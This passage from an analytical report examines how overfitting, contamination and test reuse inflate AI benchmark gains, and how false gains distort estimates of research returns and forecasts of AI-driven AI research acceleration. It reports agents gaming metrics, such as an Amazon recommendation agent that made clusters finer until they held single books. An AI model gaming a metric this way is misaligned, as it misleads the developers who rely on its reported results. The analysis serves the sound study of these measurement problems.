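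Suppose each benchmark's results depend partly on a shared ability and partly on something specific to that benchmark, in the same proportions everywhere. The correlation between two benchmarks then equals the shared fraction of the variation, so the median correlation of 0.73 implies that about three quarters is shared. The remaining quarter would include noise, real differences in skill and any overfitting to that one test. So most of the difference between an old frontier model and a new one is shared across benchmarks, and separate tricks for each benchmark are unlikely to have produced it.

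### Why strong correlations are weaker evidence than they look

Including models released years apart inflates the correlations. Epoch AI notes that its data for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Correlations are probably lower among models released within a few months of each other, which are the ones developers choose between. High correlations also don't rule out contamination, since the models with the most training data may have seen the most test questions.

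The correlations compare different models, while a fast loop compares versions of one model. Across the five post-training methods Li compared on the 1.5-billion-weight model, the rank correlation between GSM8K and MATH was 0.0. That figure is very imprecise because there were only five methods and their MATH scores were nearly identical. But it shows that agreement between benchmarks on models as different as GPT-2 and Opus 4.5 implies little about a change that moves one benchmark by 2 points.

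Developers may also be working on many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one component explains about half the variation in scores and describes two possible causes. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

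The second-largest component is slight evidence for the contingent world, though it is only borderline significant. It is high for models that do well on agent tasks but poorly on vision and advanced math, and the five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at math as a result. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training environments is stronger evidence for the contingent world, though those environments could also improve models generally.

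In a contingent world, gains would be real on every task that a developer had trained for but would fail on other tasks. The METR maintainers' complaints about code quality suggest that this sometimes happens. Epoch AI proposes testing models on an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether the scores follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what a company trained its models on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Well-known benchmarks would also make models look narrower than they are, because benchmarks attract more attention when the best models fail on them.

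## Separating the score that guides a search from the score that confirms it

Audits of published methods often come years after developers have adopted them, but developers can build retesting into their own search loop. They can use a fast score to guide the search through many trials, then put the best candidates through a slower, more demanding test on runs or data that the search never used. Only changes that pass this confirmation test count as gains.

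### Testing the survivors again

Suppose a developer screens 100 ideas, of which 5 are real improvements, using a test with a power of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The developer then runs a second, independent test with the same error rates on every idea that passes the first. The table shows the average results.

| Stage | Ideas tested | Real ideas that pass | Worthless ideas that pass | Share real |
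|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 100 | 4 | 4.75 | 46% |
| Confirmation | 8.75 | 3.2 | 0.24 | 93% |

Confirmation removes nearly all the worthless ideas and loses an average of 0.8 real ones. A single stricter test could reach the same error rates, but it would need about 62% more runs for each of the 100 ideas. Retesting only the survivors adds about 9% to the total number of runs.

Confirmation usually costs more per idea than screening, because it uses more runs, a larger model or more varied tasks. Assume that a screen costs $5 and takes 10 minutes, and that a confirmation costs $60 and takes 2 hours. The 100 screens cost $500 and take about 17 hours, and the confirmations add $525 and 17.5 hours. The loop therefore takes twice as long, and the cost of each real improvement rises from $125 to $320. In general, if a fraction f of ideas pass the screen and a confirmation takes m times as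 long, the loop becomes

1 + f × m

times as long. Here f is 0.0875 and m is 12. A developer who sends on every idea that raises the score at all will pass about half of them, and the loop will take seven times as long. *HarnessBank* (2026) keeps f small by testing new scaffolds on a random subset of tasks and passing on only those that beat their predecessor at the 5% significance level.

Running the confirmations in parallel would add only 2 hours at the end. But in a loop like *autoresearch*, each edit builds on the last, so the agent must either wait for the result or continue from a version that may be worthless.

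The arithmetic also assumes that the two tests make independent errors. If half the false alarms come from quirks of the tasks, and the confirmation uses the same tasks, about 2.5 worthless ideas will survive instead of 0.24. New tasks from the same source prevent this, but detecting proxy overfitting requires different kinds of tasks, such as the extra benchmarks that revealed overfitting in Anthropic's single-benchmark searches.

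### Screens that rank candidates wrongly

A screen can also drop the best candidate. *Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions* (2026) compared twelve training configurations in 5-minute runs on a Windows machine and a Linux machine. The Windows winner came fourth on Linux, and the Linux winner came fifth on Windows. The correlation between the two full rankings was only about 0.2. Nine configurations went on to repeated 10-minute runs, and a smaller group to 12-hour runs. The leader after 10 minutes finished third after 12 hours. Every stage used new seeds, so chance may explain some of the change in ranking. *AutoQResearch* (2026), which searches for ways to control quantum optimization algorithms, also found that scores from quick evaluations were sometimes too optimistic and could reverse the order of candidates.

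*Janus* (2026) guards against this by occasionally sending candidates to the compute-intensive test without ranking them first. Most of those tests will probably be wasted, but they can find a good idea that the screen would have rejected. They also give the developer an unselected sample for measuring how well the screen predicts the final result.

### Rerunning the leaders on fresh seeds

When Jain and Linares reran the leading spacecraft controllers on new seeds, the winner changed in both problems. In the rendezvous problem, the best single run ended an average of 0.094 meters from the target. The system instead promoted a controller with a smaller network, which was more reproducible and averaged 0.101 meters over ten new seeds. In the second problem, the spacecraft had to dock without entering a forbidden zone, and lower scores were better. The best run scored 0.33, but its settings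 averaged 0.61 on new seeds, and a larger network that averaged 0.38 replaced it.

When the system undid the agent's docking edits one at a time, only the changes to the number of training examples and the length of training mattered. A controller with just those two changes still beat the baseline by about five standard deviations. The learning-rate change had also seemed to matter until the team measured the noise over ten seeds.

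The noise estimate comes from the untuned baseline, however, so it is too coarse for judging late edits, and a loop that has improved a lot needs to measure its noise again. In the rendezvous problem, the baseline's standard deviation was 0.26 meters and the finished controller's was 0.007. The system treats an edit as having no effect if undoing it changes the error by less than half the baseline's standard deviation, or 0.13 meters, which is more than the finished controller's entire error. Undoing four such edits together nearly doubled the error, to 0.192 meters, but that increase is only about a third of the baseline's standard deviation and so still below the threshold.

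### The fuzz-testing analogy

He and colleagues model this separation on fuzz testing, which looks for software bugs by running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs. Few inputs cause a crash, so a fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input reached, called coverage, and generates more variants of inputs that reached new parts. Coverage only guides the search, and an input counts as exposing a bug only if the program crashes or a separate checker detects a violation.

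Coverage records what a run did, whereas an ordinary screening score estimates the final result. That record helps to choose the next run even when nearly every run fails. He et al. want automated research to have a similar signal that takes little compute, tracks real progress and is hard to game, along with a separate validator that returns only a verdict. They don't claim to have found that signal. They note that even in fuzzing, where coverage correlates with finding bugs, the fuzzer with the most coverage doesn't always find the most bugs.

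In their worked example, an agent runs experiments in a simulated world and submits a law of physics. After each experiment, the team showed the agent how far its current law was from the data it had collected and what range of conditions it had covered. In a world with three hidden kinds of particle, the agent without this feedback submitted a law that predicted accurately enough to pass, but its explanation scored 0.4, below the required 0.75. With the feedback, its explanation scored 1.0 and its prediction error was 90 times smaller.

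The team presents this single pair of runs as an existence proof. Both runs had the same hidden grading, so the comparison is evidence only about steering, and the claim that protected validation reduces false discoveries remains untested. A protected test can also be too weak. In an older run, an agent predicted every held-out trajectory to within the noise and still named the wrong force.

### Metric fixation in production

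A confirmation score can't help if the metric itself is wrong. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks and more than 220 experiments at Amazon, where agents worked on two parts of a book recommendation system. One part sorts books into a hierarchy of clusters and is scored on how similar the books in each cluster are. The agent found it could raise this score by making the clusters finer, until the deepest ones held single books and the hierarchy was useless.

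The team limited the number of levels and added a measure of whether the clusters were usable. It also reported several metrics to the agent, explained in the instructions why each one mattered, and had people check results between runs. These changes reduced the fixation but did not end it, because the agent never assessed whether it had been given the right metric to optimize. In 15 runs and more than 150 experiments, no result met the team's targets for similarity, genre purity and cluster size at the same time. The team concluded that the targets conflicted, so the failure was due to the task as well as the agent. It then designed a separate processing step outside the model.

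The other part of the system predicts a customer's next purchase, and each experiment took 9 to 19 hours. After the search, the team tested its best model on 11 dates. The model's six suggestions included the next purchase 6.90% of the time on the best date and 6.18% on average, compared with 3.79% for the hand-tuned baseline. The paper's headline figure uses the best date, which gives a gain of 3.1 points, but the gain using the average is 2.4 points. This check took little compute relative to the search because it needed no new training, but it doesn't show how much the result would vary if the team retrained the model. Neither metric has been checked against what customers do, and online trials are under way.

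### Judging ideas before running them

An agent can also filter ideas before the screen by predicting which ones will work. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) studied how reliable such predictions are, using public logs of agents that tried to improve published machine-learning systems. The share of edits that helped fell from 70% in the first two rounds to 43% in the sixth round and later, and the average gain fell from 3.6% to 0.3%.

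Ji and Ding showed language models 366 pairs of proposed edits with the results hidden and asked which edit was better. Each model judged each pair in both orders, and its answer counted only if the two judgments agreed. Accuracy fell from 82.8% early in a search to 56.9% once three or more successful edits had accumulated, even though the share of pairs with a counted answer rose from 76% to 85%. Showing the models the most similar past edits, and whether each had worked, raised late accuracy to 83.5%.

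Late pairs may be harder. When the average gain is 0.3%, chance also affects which edits the logs record as successes, which would make any judge look worse. But no judge could score 83.5% if the late results were mostly luck, so missing information about past attempts is probably part of the explanation. In live searches on a small language model, choosing ideas with this memory improved the best score by 10.7% over 100 experiments, compared with 7.1% for a plain loop. The loops were optimizing these same scores, so the results are evidence that the memory guides the search better, but the improvements would still need confirmation.

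A good filter also makes the later tests more reliable. If it raised the number of real ideas among the 100 from 5 to 10, the screen would pass 8 real ideas and 4.5 worthless ones, so 64% of the ideas that passed would be real before any confirmation.

### Confirmation tests wear out

Each time developers act on a confirmation result, information about the protected data leaks into the search. If a developer submits a worthless idea in ten slightly different forms, it has a 40% chance of passing a test with a 5% false positive rate at least once, assuming the results are independent. Returning only a pass or a fail, as the one-bit version of the Ladder does, slows the leak but doesn't stop it.

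Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much reusing a test can inflate its score. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds, and the loop kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. In a study whose design they had fixed in advance, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. When they started GEPA, a published prompt optimizer, from a strong program with 16 validation questions, it reported gains of 25 points on two tasks, but the held-out gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

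Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removes the average bias in the reported gain, using a tenth as many evaluations as the search. The typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. With 64 questions, this check can expose a large false gain but can't confirm a small real one.

A developer with 2,000 protected tasks could divide them into four sets of 500 and retire each set after one use. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error of each score would be 2.2 points, compared with 1.1 points if all 2,000 tasks were used at once. Using a new set for each test therefore makes the scores less precise, unless the developer keeps adding tasks.

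### Small real gains that a strict test rejects

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for agents that edit their own prompts. The test works like a bet that starts with a stake of 1. Each task that only the new prompt solves multiplies the stake by 1.5, and each task that only the old prompt solves halves it. The agent adopts the new prompt if the stake reaches 20. A worthless edit has at most a 5% chance of reaching that threshold, but this limit applies to each decision separately, so false gains can still accumulate over a long search.

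In runs with one large improvement planted among noisy edits, a loop that accepted any rise in the score kept 3 or more edits per run, and 30% to 42% of them were false. The betting test accepted only the planted improvement. But even with no losses, the test needs eight wins to reach its threshold of 20, and eight is a fifth of the 40 tasks in these experiments. When ZayxShawn planted a smaller improvement of about 18 points, the betting test kept 14 points on average, while the loop that accepted any rise kept all 18. An edit worth 1 or 2 points would almost never pass the betting test.

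Hu and Tang compared several acceptance rules over whole searches, and none reliably beat the lenient rule of keeping any rewrite that raised the score. On a question-classification task, a conventional significance test missed 7.4 points of real improvement with one model and 12.3 with another. Choosing a rewrite on half of the questions and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points behind the lenient rule, with a standard error of 1.2. This was a weak version of the two-stage design because each half had only 8 questions and the search reused them every round.

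How strict a test should be depends on how much harm a bad edit does. If worthless edits have no effect at all, accepting them costs nothing except clutter, and a lenient loop collects more of the small gains. Under a simple model, Hu and Tang show that the best threshold for a measured gain is

−μ × e²/s²

where μ is the average true effect of a proposed edit, s is the standard deviation of the true effects, and e is that of the measurement error. With e = 1.7 points and s = 1, the threshold is 0.3 points if the average edit does 0.1 points of harm, and 1.4 if it does 0.5. In their own runs, most rewrites after the first were harmful, by 0.2 to 13.5 points on average, so the model calls for a strict test. They suggest that reusing the questions may already provide one, because the current version's lucky score is hard for the next candidate to beat.

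Stricter checks also can't make up for weak ideas. In *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*, Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) ran a preregistered test in which a very small language model proposed rules for factory scheduling and for moving computing work from vehicles to roadside units. Three sets of checks, from minimal to strict, filtered the same 20 proposals, and a hidden test scored each winner once. Stricter checks did not increase the model's lead over random proposals in either task. Adding the random proposals to the pool improved the scheduling results, but the team thought of that analysis after seeing the data. The checks tested whether a rule obeyed constraints and held up under stress, so the study provides little evidence about retesting scores on fresh data.

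Developers can keep small gains by confirming them together. With the run-to-run variation that Shen and colleagues measured in coding agents, confirming a single edit worth 0.5 points takes about 90 runs of each version. If their effects add up, ten such edits are worth 5 points, which a few runs of each version would confirm. The loop can accept edits leniently during the search, and the developer can periodically test the accumulated version against the last confirmed one. However, worthless edits get through along with the good ones, and if the combined test fails, the developer has to undo all ten or test them separately.

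## What false gains do to measured research returns

A developer who keeps a worthless edit usually loses a little time and money, but false gains have larger effects when forecasters use a whole field's gains to estimate its research returns, r. Here r is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, and efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. False gains add to measured progress but not to real progress, so they usually make r look higher than it is. The error matters most for forecasts of what would happen if AI systems took over AI research, because the predictions change sharply when r crosses 1.

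### Why 1 is the threshold

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, explains the threshold with a toy model. AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of hardware. At first the hardware can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AI researchers.

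The second doubling needs more papers than the first because researchers find the easiest ideas first. If it needs 6 papers, two AI researchers take 3 months, and if the third needs 18, four take 4.5 months. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second takes 1.5 months, and every later one takes three quarters as long as the one before it. The toy model then reaches infinite efficiency after 8 months, though real software would hit some limit first. Progress accelerates only if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last. In the long run, r is about 0.63 in the slowing example and 1.7 in the accelerating one.

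Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* writes the same idea as an equation for the growth rate of efficiency A, given research effort E:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, λ measures how much extra effort adds at any one time, and θ is a constant. If A and E both grow at steady rates, the left side is constant, so the two effects on the right must balance. This happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as E, and that ratio is r:

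r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of E)

If efficiency and effort both triple every year, r is 1. If effort only doubles while efficiency triples, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6.

Once AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, because more efficient software lets the same hardware run more AI researchers. The right side is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ > β, or equivalently r > 1. In that case, progress speeds up without any new hardware. Epoch AI cautions that the equation treats thinking as the only input to research. If progress also depends on experiments that still need as many resources when software improves, the equation overstates the case for acceleration.

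### The bias from a false share

Let G be the measured growth in the logarithm of efficiency over some period, and H the growth in the logarithm of effort. The measured r is G/H. If a share s of G is false, the real growth is (1 − s)G, so

measured r = true r / (1 − s)

With s = 0.25, a measured r of 1.2 corresponds to a true r of 0.9, so research that seemed able to accelerate by itself would slow down. A measured r above 1 corresponds to a true r of exactly 1 when s = 1 − 1/r, which is 17% for a measured r of 1.2, 29% for 1.4 and 50% for 2.

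Because s is a share of the logarithm, its effect on yearly growth factors is larger than it may seem. If measured efficiency triples each year and a quarter of the logarithmic progress is false (s = 0.25), the true factor is 3^0.75, or about 2.3.

Progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1, but the change in pace can be gradual. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models each doubling of software as taking 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. The parameter p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers working in parallel doubles, and the median guess is 0.3. With that value of p, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last if r is 1.2, and about 2% more if r is 0.9. If r stayed constant for 20 doublings, a doubling would then take half as long as the first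 with an r of 1.2, and 1.6 times as long with an r of 0.9.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose a test overstates efficiency by a factor F. Measured growth equals real growth plus the growth of F, so a constant F doesn't affect r. For example, the share of passing patches that METR's maintainers would merge showed no clear decline, so the tests may overstate the level of ability but still give roughly the right growth rate.

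For a quarter of a measured threefold yearly gain to be false, F would have to grow by a factor of 3^0.25, or 32%, every year. After five years, the test would overstate efficiency by four times as much as at the start. A one-time increase in F matters less over a longer period. If F doubles once while measured efficiency triples every year, the false share of the gain is 63% over one year but 6% over ten.

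Picking the best of many noisy runs contributes little to growth in F. When no variant is a real improvement, the expected lead of the best one is 2.5 standard deviations with 100 variants and 3.9 with 10,000. With the noise typical of coding agents, those leads are 3.0 and 4.6 points. Running a hundred times as many experiments therefore adds only 1.6 points from luck, while average test scores in METR's sample rose by about 28 points a year.

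This luck also doesn't accumulate if developers remeasure the baseline. Suppose a team picks the best of 100 worthless variants in each of ten rounds and reports a 3-point gain each time. The reported gains add up to 30 points, but rerunning the original and final systems would show no difference. An estimate of r that compares whole models at different dates therefore includes at most the luck in those models' scores, while one that adds up the gains claimed in papers could include the luck from every round.

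### Gains that tests hide

Some errors lower measured r. For example, over-strict tests can cap scores while ability keeps improving. Suppose for simplicity that every model fails the 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's audit found flawed. A model that solves 80% of the sound tasks then scores 67% overall, and one that solves 95% scores 79%.

Researchers who combine benchmarks usually convert scores to log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), because a point gained near 100% represents more ability than a point gained near 50%. On that scale, the two models differ by 1.56 on the sound tasks but by 0.65 in the published scores. A researcher who assumed a maximum score of 100% would miss 58% of the progress, and an r based on this benchmark alone would be less than half its true value. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lists benchmark errors among the limitations its combined index inherits,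 for the same reason.

Errors in measured effort also affect r. If effort and efficiency both triple each year but the data show effort quadrupling, measured r will be 0.79 instead of 1. Counts of merged code could easily overstate effort growth, because AI tools can make code much faster to write without making research much faster.

### Effort wasted on false leads

False gains also reduce the real progress researchers get from their effort, because some of that effort goes into building on changes that do nothing. If the wasted share of effort stays constant, progress is slower but r doesn't change, because useful effort still grows at the same rate as total effort. If the wasted share rises, r falls.

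Suppose a field increases its effort tenfold by testing many more ideas, and the share of good ideas among them falls from 10% to 2%. With the noisy test from the earlier example, the share of accepted ideas that work then falls from 53% to 17%. If most of the effort goes into building on accepted ideas, useful effort rises only about 3.2-fold, so r measured against total effort is about half what it would have been. This is a real decline in returns, not a measurement error, so estimates of r from human research may not apply to AI researchers that waste more effort than people do.

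*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a related loss in the feedback loop. In its model, only a fraction of the potential gain from a more capable AI survives development and returns, after a delay, as capability in a validated successor. If false gains reduce that fraction, each generation of AI contributes less to the next.

### Why fast loops look better than slow ones

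Comparing the measured returns of different kinds of research can mislead because their false shares differ. Suppose scaffold research has a measured r of 1.5 and a false share of one half, while pretraining research has an r of 1.1 and a false share of 5%. The true values are 0.75 and 1.05, but a company that used the measured values to allocate its budget would move money from pretraining to scaffolds.

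Fast loops have another advantage that has nothing to do with false scores. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to help most where checking a result costs little, as in making models run faster, and less where it costs a lot, as in designing new architectures. They show why this might produce only a temporary spurt. If training has two necessary parts whose computing costs add up, then overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each part:

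1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose both parts start at an efficiency of 2, so A is 1. A tenfold improvement in the second part raises A only to 1.8, and even an infinite improvement would raise it only to 2. A researcher who measured only the second part would report a tenfold gain. On a log scale, about three quarters of that gain would not carry over to training as a whole.

This matters for the forecasts because they assume fixed hardware. Forethought suggests that AI researchers without enough computing power for large experiments could work on fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting instead. In those areas, researchers make most decisions from quick tests, and audits have found the most overfitting. The share of false gains during such a period could therefore be higher than in the historical data used to estimate r.

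Whether a gain is false also depends on what the AI is used for. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are valuable across the economy. For a bank, an agent that gets better only at tasks with a clear score, such as speeding up training code, has overfitted. But the gain is real for the feedback loop, which depends only on the narrow ability. The loop could then accelerate while the economy sees little benefit, and an r based on narrow measures would correctly predict the acceleration but not the small economic benefit.

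The choice of index can reverse the ranking of two models. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall Epoch Capabilities Index but trails it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version. Software engineering is probably closer to what AI research requires, though mathematics matters too.

### How large the false share could be

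Nobody has measured s for AI as a whole over several years, but audits of particular tests suggest that it varies. On ImageNet it was about zero, because gains on the old images carried over fully to new ones. On SWE-bench Verified it may have been negative between 2023 and 2025, since contamination seems to have inflated older models' scores more than newer models'. On SWE-bench Multilingual, about three fifths of the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 disappeared when the testers blocked access to published fixes. In automated scaffold searches, overfitting accounted for 54% of the average gain.

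Those shares are in score points, so they don't translate directly into shares of log efficiency. They also come from tests that researchers had reason to suspect. Tricks that work on only one benchmark have little effect on an index that combines dozens, and about three quarters of the variation in scores is common to different benchmarks. As a judgment rather than an estimate, a false share between 0 and 25% seems plausible for such an index, and a half or more for scaffold gains measured on the tasks that guided the search.

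### Chess, image recognition and other software

Epoch AI's best data on r come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Whenever developers improve it, they estimate the gain in Elo, a rating of playing strength. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have strengthened the engine by the same amount. It measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

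For four other kinds of software, the only data were an average rate of improvement and the number of people publishing in the field. The table gives Forethought's central estimates and the share of measured gains that would have to be false to lower each estimate to 1.

| Software | What improved | r | False share that would bring r to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Strength for a given computing time | 0.83 | Already below 1 |
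| Linear programming (optimization under constraints) | Solver efficiency | 1.1 | 9% |
| Image recognition | Computation needed for training | 1.4 | 29% |
| Reinforcement learning | Practice needed for training | 1.6 | 38% |
| Satisfiability (whether a logical formula can be true) | Solver efficiency | 3.5 | 71% |

Stockfish developers work in a fast loop, testing many small changes and keeping the ones that help. If the estimates of Elo gains come from the same games that decided which changes to accept, they include some luck, which would accumulate when the gains are added up. The true r would then be even lower than 0.83, so false gains can't change the conclusion that chess gives weak evidence against acceleration. Proxy overfitting is probably small, because playing strength is what the developers want.

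The image recognition estimate is also fairly safe, because a false share of 29% would contradict the evidence that ImageNet gains hold up on new images. Statistical uncertainty is a bigger problem, since the estimate's 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.8 and 2.4. The estimate also measures only the computation needed to train an image classifier, and reducing that computation might not make AI any better at research.

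The reinforcement learning estimate is the most exposed to false gains. Its data measure how much practice a program needs to reach a given level on Atari games. The reanalysis by Agarwal and colleagues erased or reversed several widely cited gains on Atari 100k, a related test. It is therefore possible that 38% of the measured gains are false, which would remove all the evidence for acceleration from this estimate.

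Epoch AI gives the chess estimate the most weight because the data are better, while Forethought gives more weight to image recognition because it is closer to modern AI. This difference in weighting, which has little to do with false gains, determines whether the central estimate is above or below 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also find that estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models straddle 1, and consider the measures of both effort and progress very imperfect.

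### From 1.4 to 1.2 in five steps

Forethought starts from the image recognition estimate and adjusts it to describe AI systems that automate all AI research on fixed hardware.

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training, scaffolds and prompts add further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
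| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for ideas that work only on larger hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software nears its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 shows how much the measure of progress matters. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy on ImageNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI, using a different method, found a doubling time of 9 months. Forethought uses the ratio of the two to remove gains that depended on growing hardware, which has the same effect on r as a false share of 44%. Hernandez and Brown also argued that models that are efficient on such benchmarks are promising candidates for scaling up. Most estimates of software progress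 depend on this assumption about transfer.

The post-training factor of 1.45 is the most susceptible to false gains. Forethought cites an analysis in which individual post-training techniques often improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would, but only in particular domains. Suppose a technique raises a score by 5 points, as much as five times the computation would, but 2 of those points are false. If the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of computation, the real gain is equivalent to using 5^(3/5), or about 2.6, times the computation.

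If post-training added nothing, the final estimate would be about 0.8 instead of 1.2. It would fall to 1 if slightly more than half of the 45% boost from post-training were false. About the same share of the gains in the scaffold searches was overfitted, but those searches measured gains on the tasks they had optimized for, so the overfitted share is probably lower for post-training as a whole.

Forethought assumes that r is log-uniformly distributed between 0.4 and 3.6, which gives a chance of about 60% that progress accelerates at first. The table shows how this chance changes if a share s of the measured progress is false, which multiplies every value of r by 1 − s.

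| False share | Median r | Chance that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 58% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 54% |
| 25% | 0.9 | 45% |
| 50% | 0.6 | 27% |

If 25% of the measured gains are false, acceleration goes from probable to slightly less likely than not. The range of estimates is so wide that even a false share of 50% doesn't rule out acceleration. Applying the same share to the whole chain is also pessimistic, because the starting estimate comes from a test that showed little sign of overfitting.

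False gains have less effect on another of Forethought's conclusions, that progress would be very fast at first. Its median guess is that full automation would immediately make software progress 8 times as fast. That estimate comes mostly from surveys of researchers and a simple economic model, not from r. Progress can also stay fast for a while with an r below 1. In an example from Forethought, software first doubles in a month and r is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

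### Progress measured by benchmark scores

Estimates for language models usually depend on benchmarks, which exposes them to contamination and overfitting. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes the capability score C that underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index and relates it to the computation F used in training:

C = k × ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability a given increase in computation adds, and b rises as algorithms improve. The team estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, assuming that the models within each generation differed only in scale. At fixed computation, the capability of frontier models rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing this rise by the average k of 0.168 and taking the exponential gives an efficiency gain of about 6x a year.

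The exponential makes the estimate sensitive to small errors. If a quarter of the yearly rise were false, the gain would be 3.8x instead of 6x. That quarter is 0.074 units, or about 7% of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on this scale. The value of k has a larger effect. The yearly gain was 4x, 5x or 20x depending on which generation of Llama models the team used, and the full range was 1x to 50x.

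The inflation partly cancels if it affects both parts of the calculation. If contamination inflated all capability differences by 10%, k and the yearly rise would both be 10% too high, and their ratio would not change. If larger models memorized more test questions than smaller ones in the same generation, k alone would be too high, and the method would understate algorithmic progress.

Combining many benchmarks gives some protection against inflated scores on any one of them. The combined score predicted METR's time horizons well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect prediction. SWE-bench Verified alone had a negative R², which is worse than predicting a constant, though few models had both scores. Inflation from scaffolds is harder to average out, because many of the benchmark results came from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models. If scaffolds improve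 each year, the method counts the improvement as algorithmic progress. Forethought would count it too, since its definition of software includes scaffolds, but it would inflate an estimate of progress in training methods alone.

False alarms are also a problem for anyone using such an index to test whether AI is already accelerating AI research. When the team ran its method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one in an average of 38% of cases, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. In the real data, growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024, just below the method's twofold threshold for an acceleration. METR's time horizons also began to double faster in 2024, which makes it less likely that this change was a false alarm.

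### When AI does only part of the research

The threshold of 1 applies when AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also covers partial automation. Progress accelerates by itself if

r × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The team defines capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so one more point on the index raises capability by a fixed percentage. It estimates the last term at 6.5 from the relation between index scores and training computation. It takes r to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. The condition then holds if each additional index point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

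To estimate the actual increase, the team used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when the measured benefit of AI tools was about zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point, well below 15%. The team thinks the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but expects the gain per point to rise as models improve.

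The estimate of r matters here too. Cunningham and colleagues cite other estimates of yearly efficiency gains. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found gains of 1.5x in pretraining at small scale and 2.5x at the frontier. For the whole development process, Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimated 3.5x and Ho (2026) estimated 10x. The table combines each estimate with threefold growth in effort to show how much each index point would have to add.

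| Measure of progress | Yearly gain | Implied r | Needed per index point | Needed if 25% of progress is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small scale | 1.5x | 0.4 | 42% | 56% |
| Pretraining, frontier scale | 2.5x | 0.8 | 18% | 25% |
| Pretraining, the team's choice | 3x | 1.0 | 15% | 21% |
| Whole process, lower estimate | 3.5x | 1.1 | 13% | 18% |
| Combined benchmarks | 6x | 1.6 | 9.4% | 12.6% |
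| Whole process, higher estimate | 10x | 2.1 | 7.3% | 9.8% |

With most of these measures, the 9% is below the threshold whether or not some of the progress is false. Only the 10x estimate would put AI above the threshold, and a false share of 25% would put AI back below it. That estimate includes post-training, where false gains are most common. The 9% is also uncertain. A METR survey found self-reported productivity gains of 1.4x to 2x, and 2x over the same 16 points gives 4.4% per point, which is below every threshold in the table.

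Inflated index scores would not change the result if they stretched all differences by the same proportion. Suppose a fifth of every difference on the index is false. The true gain would then be about 13 points instead of 16. Each point would add more to research effort, but efficiency would add fewer points, and the two changes would cancel when multiplied.

### What companies report about their own research

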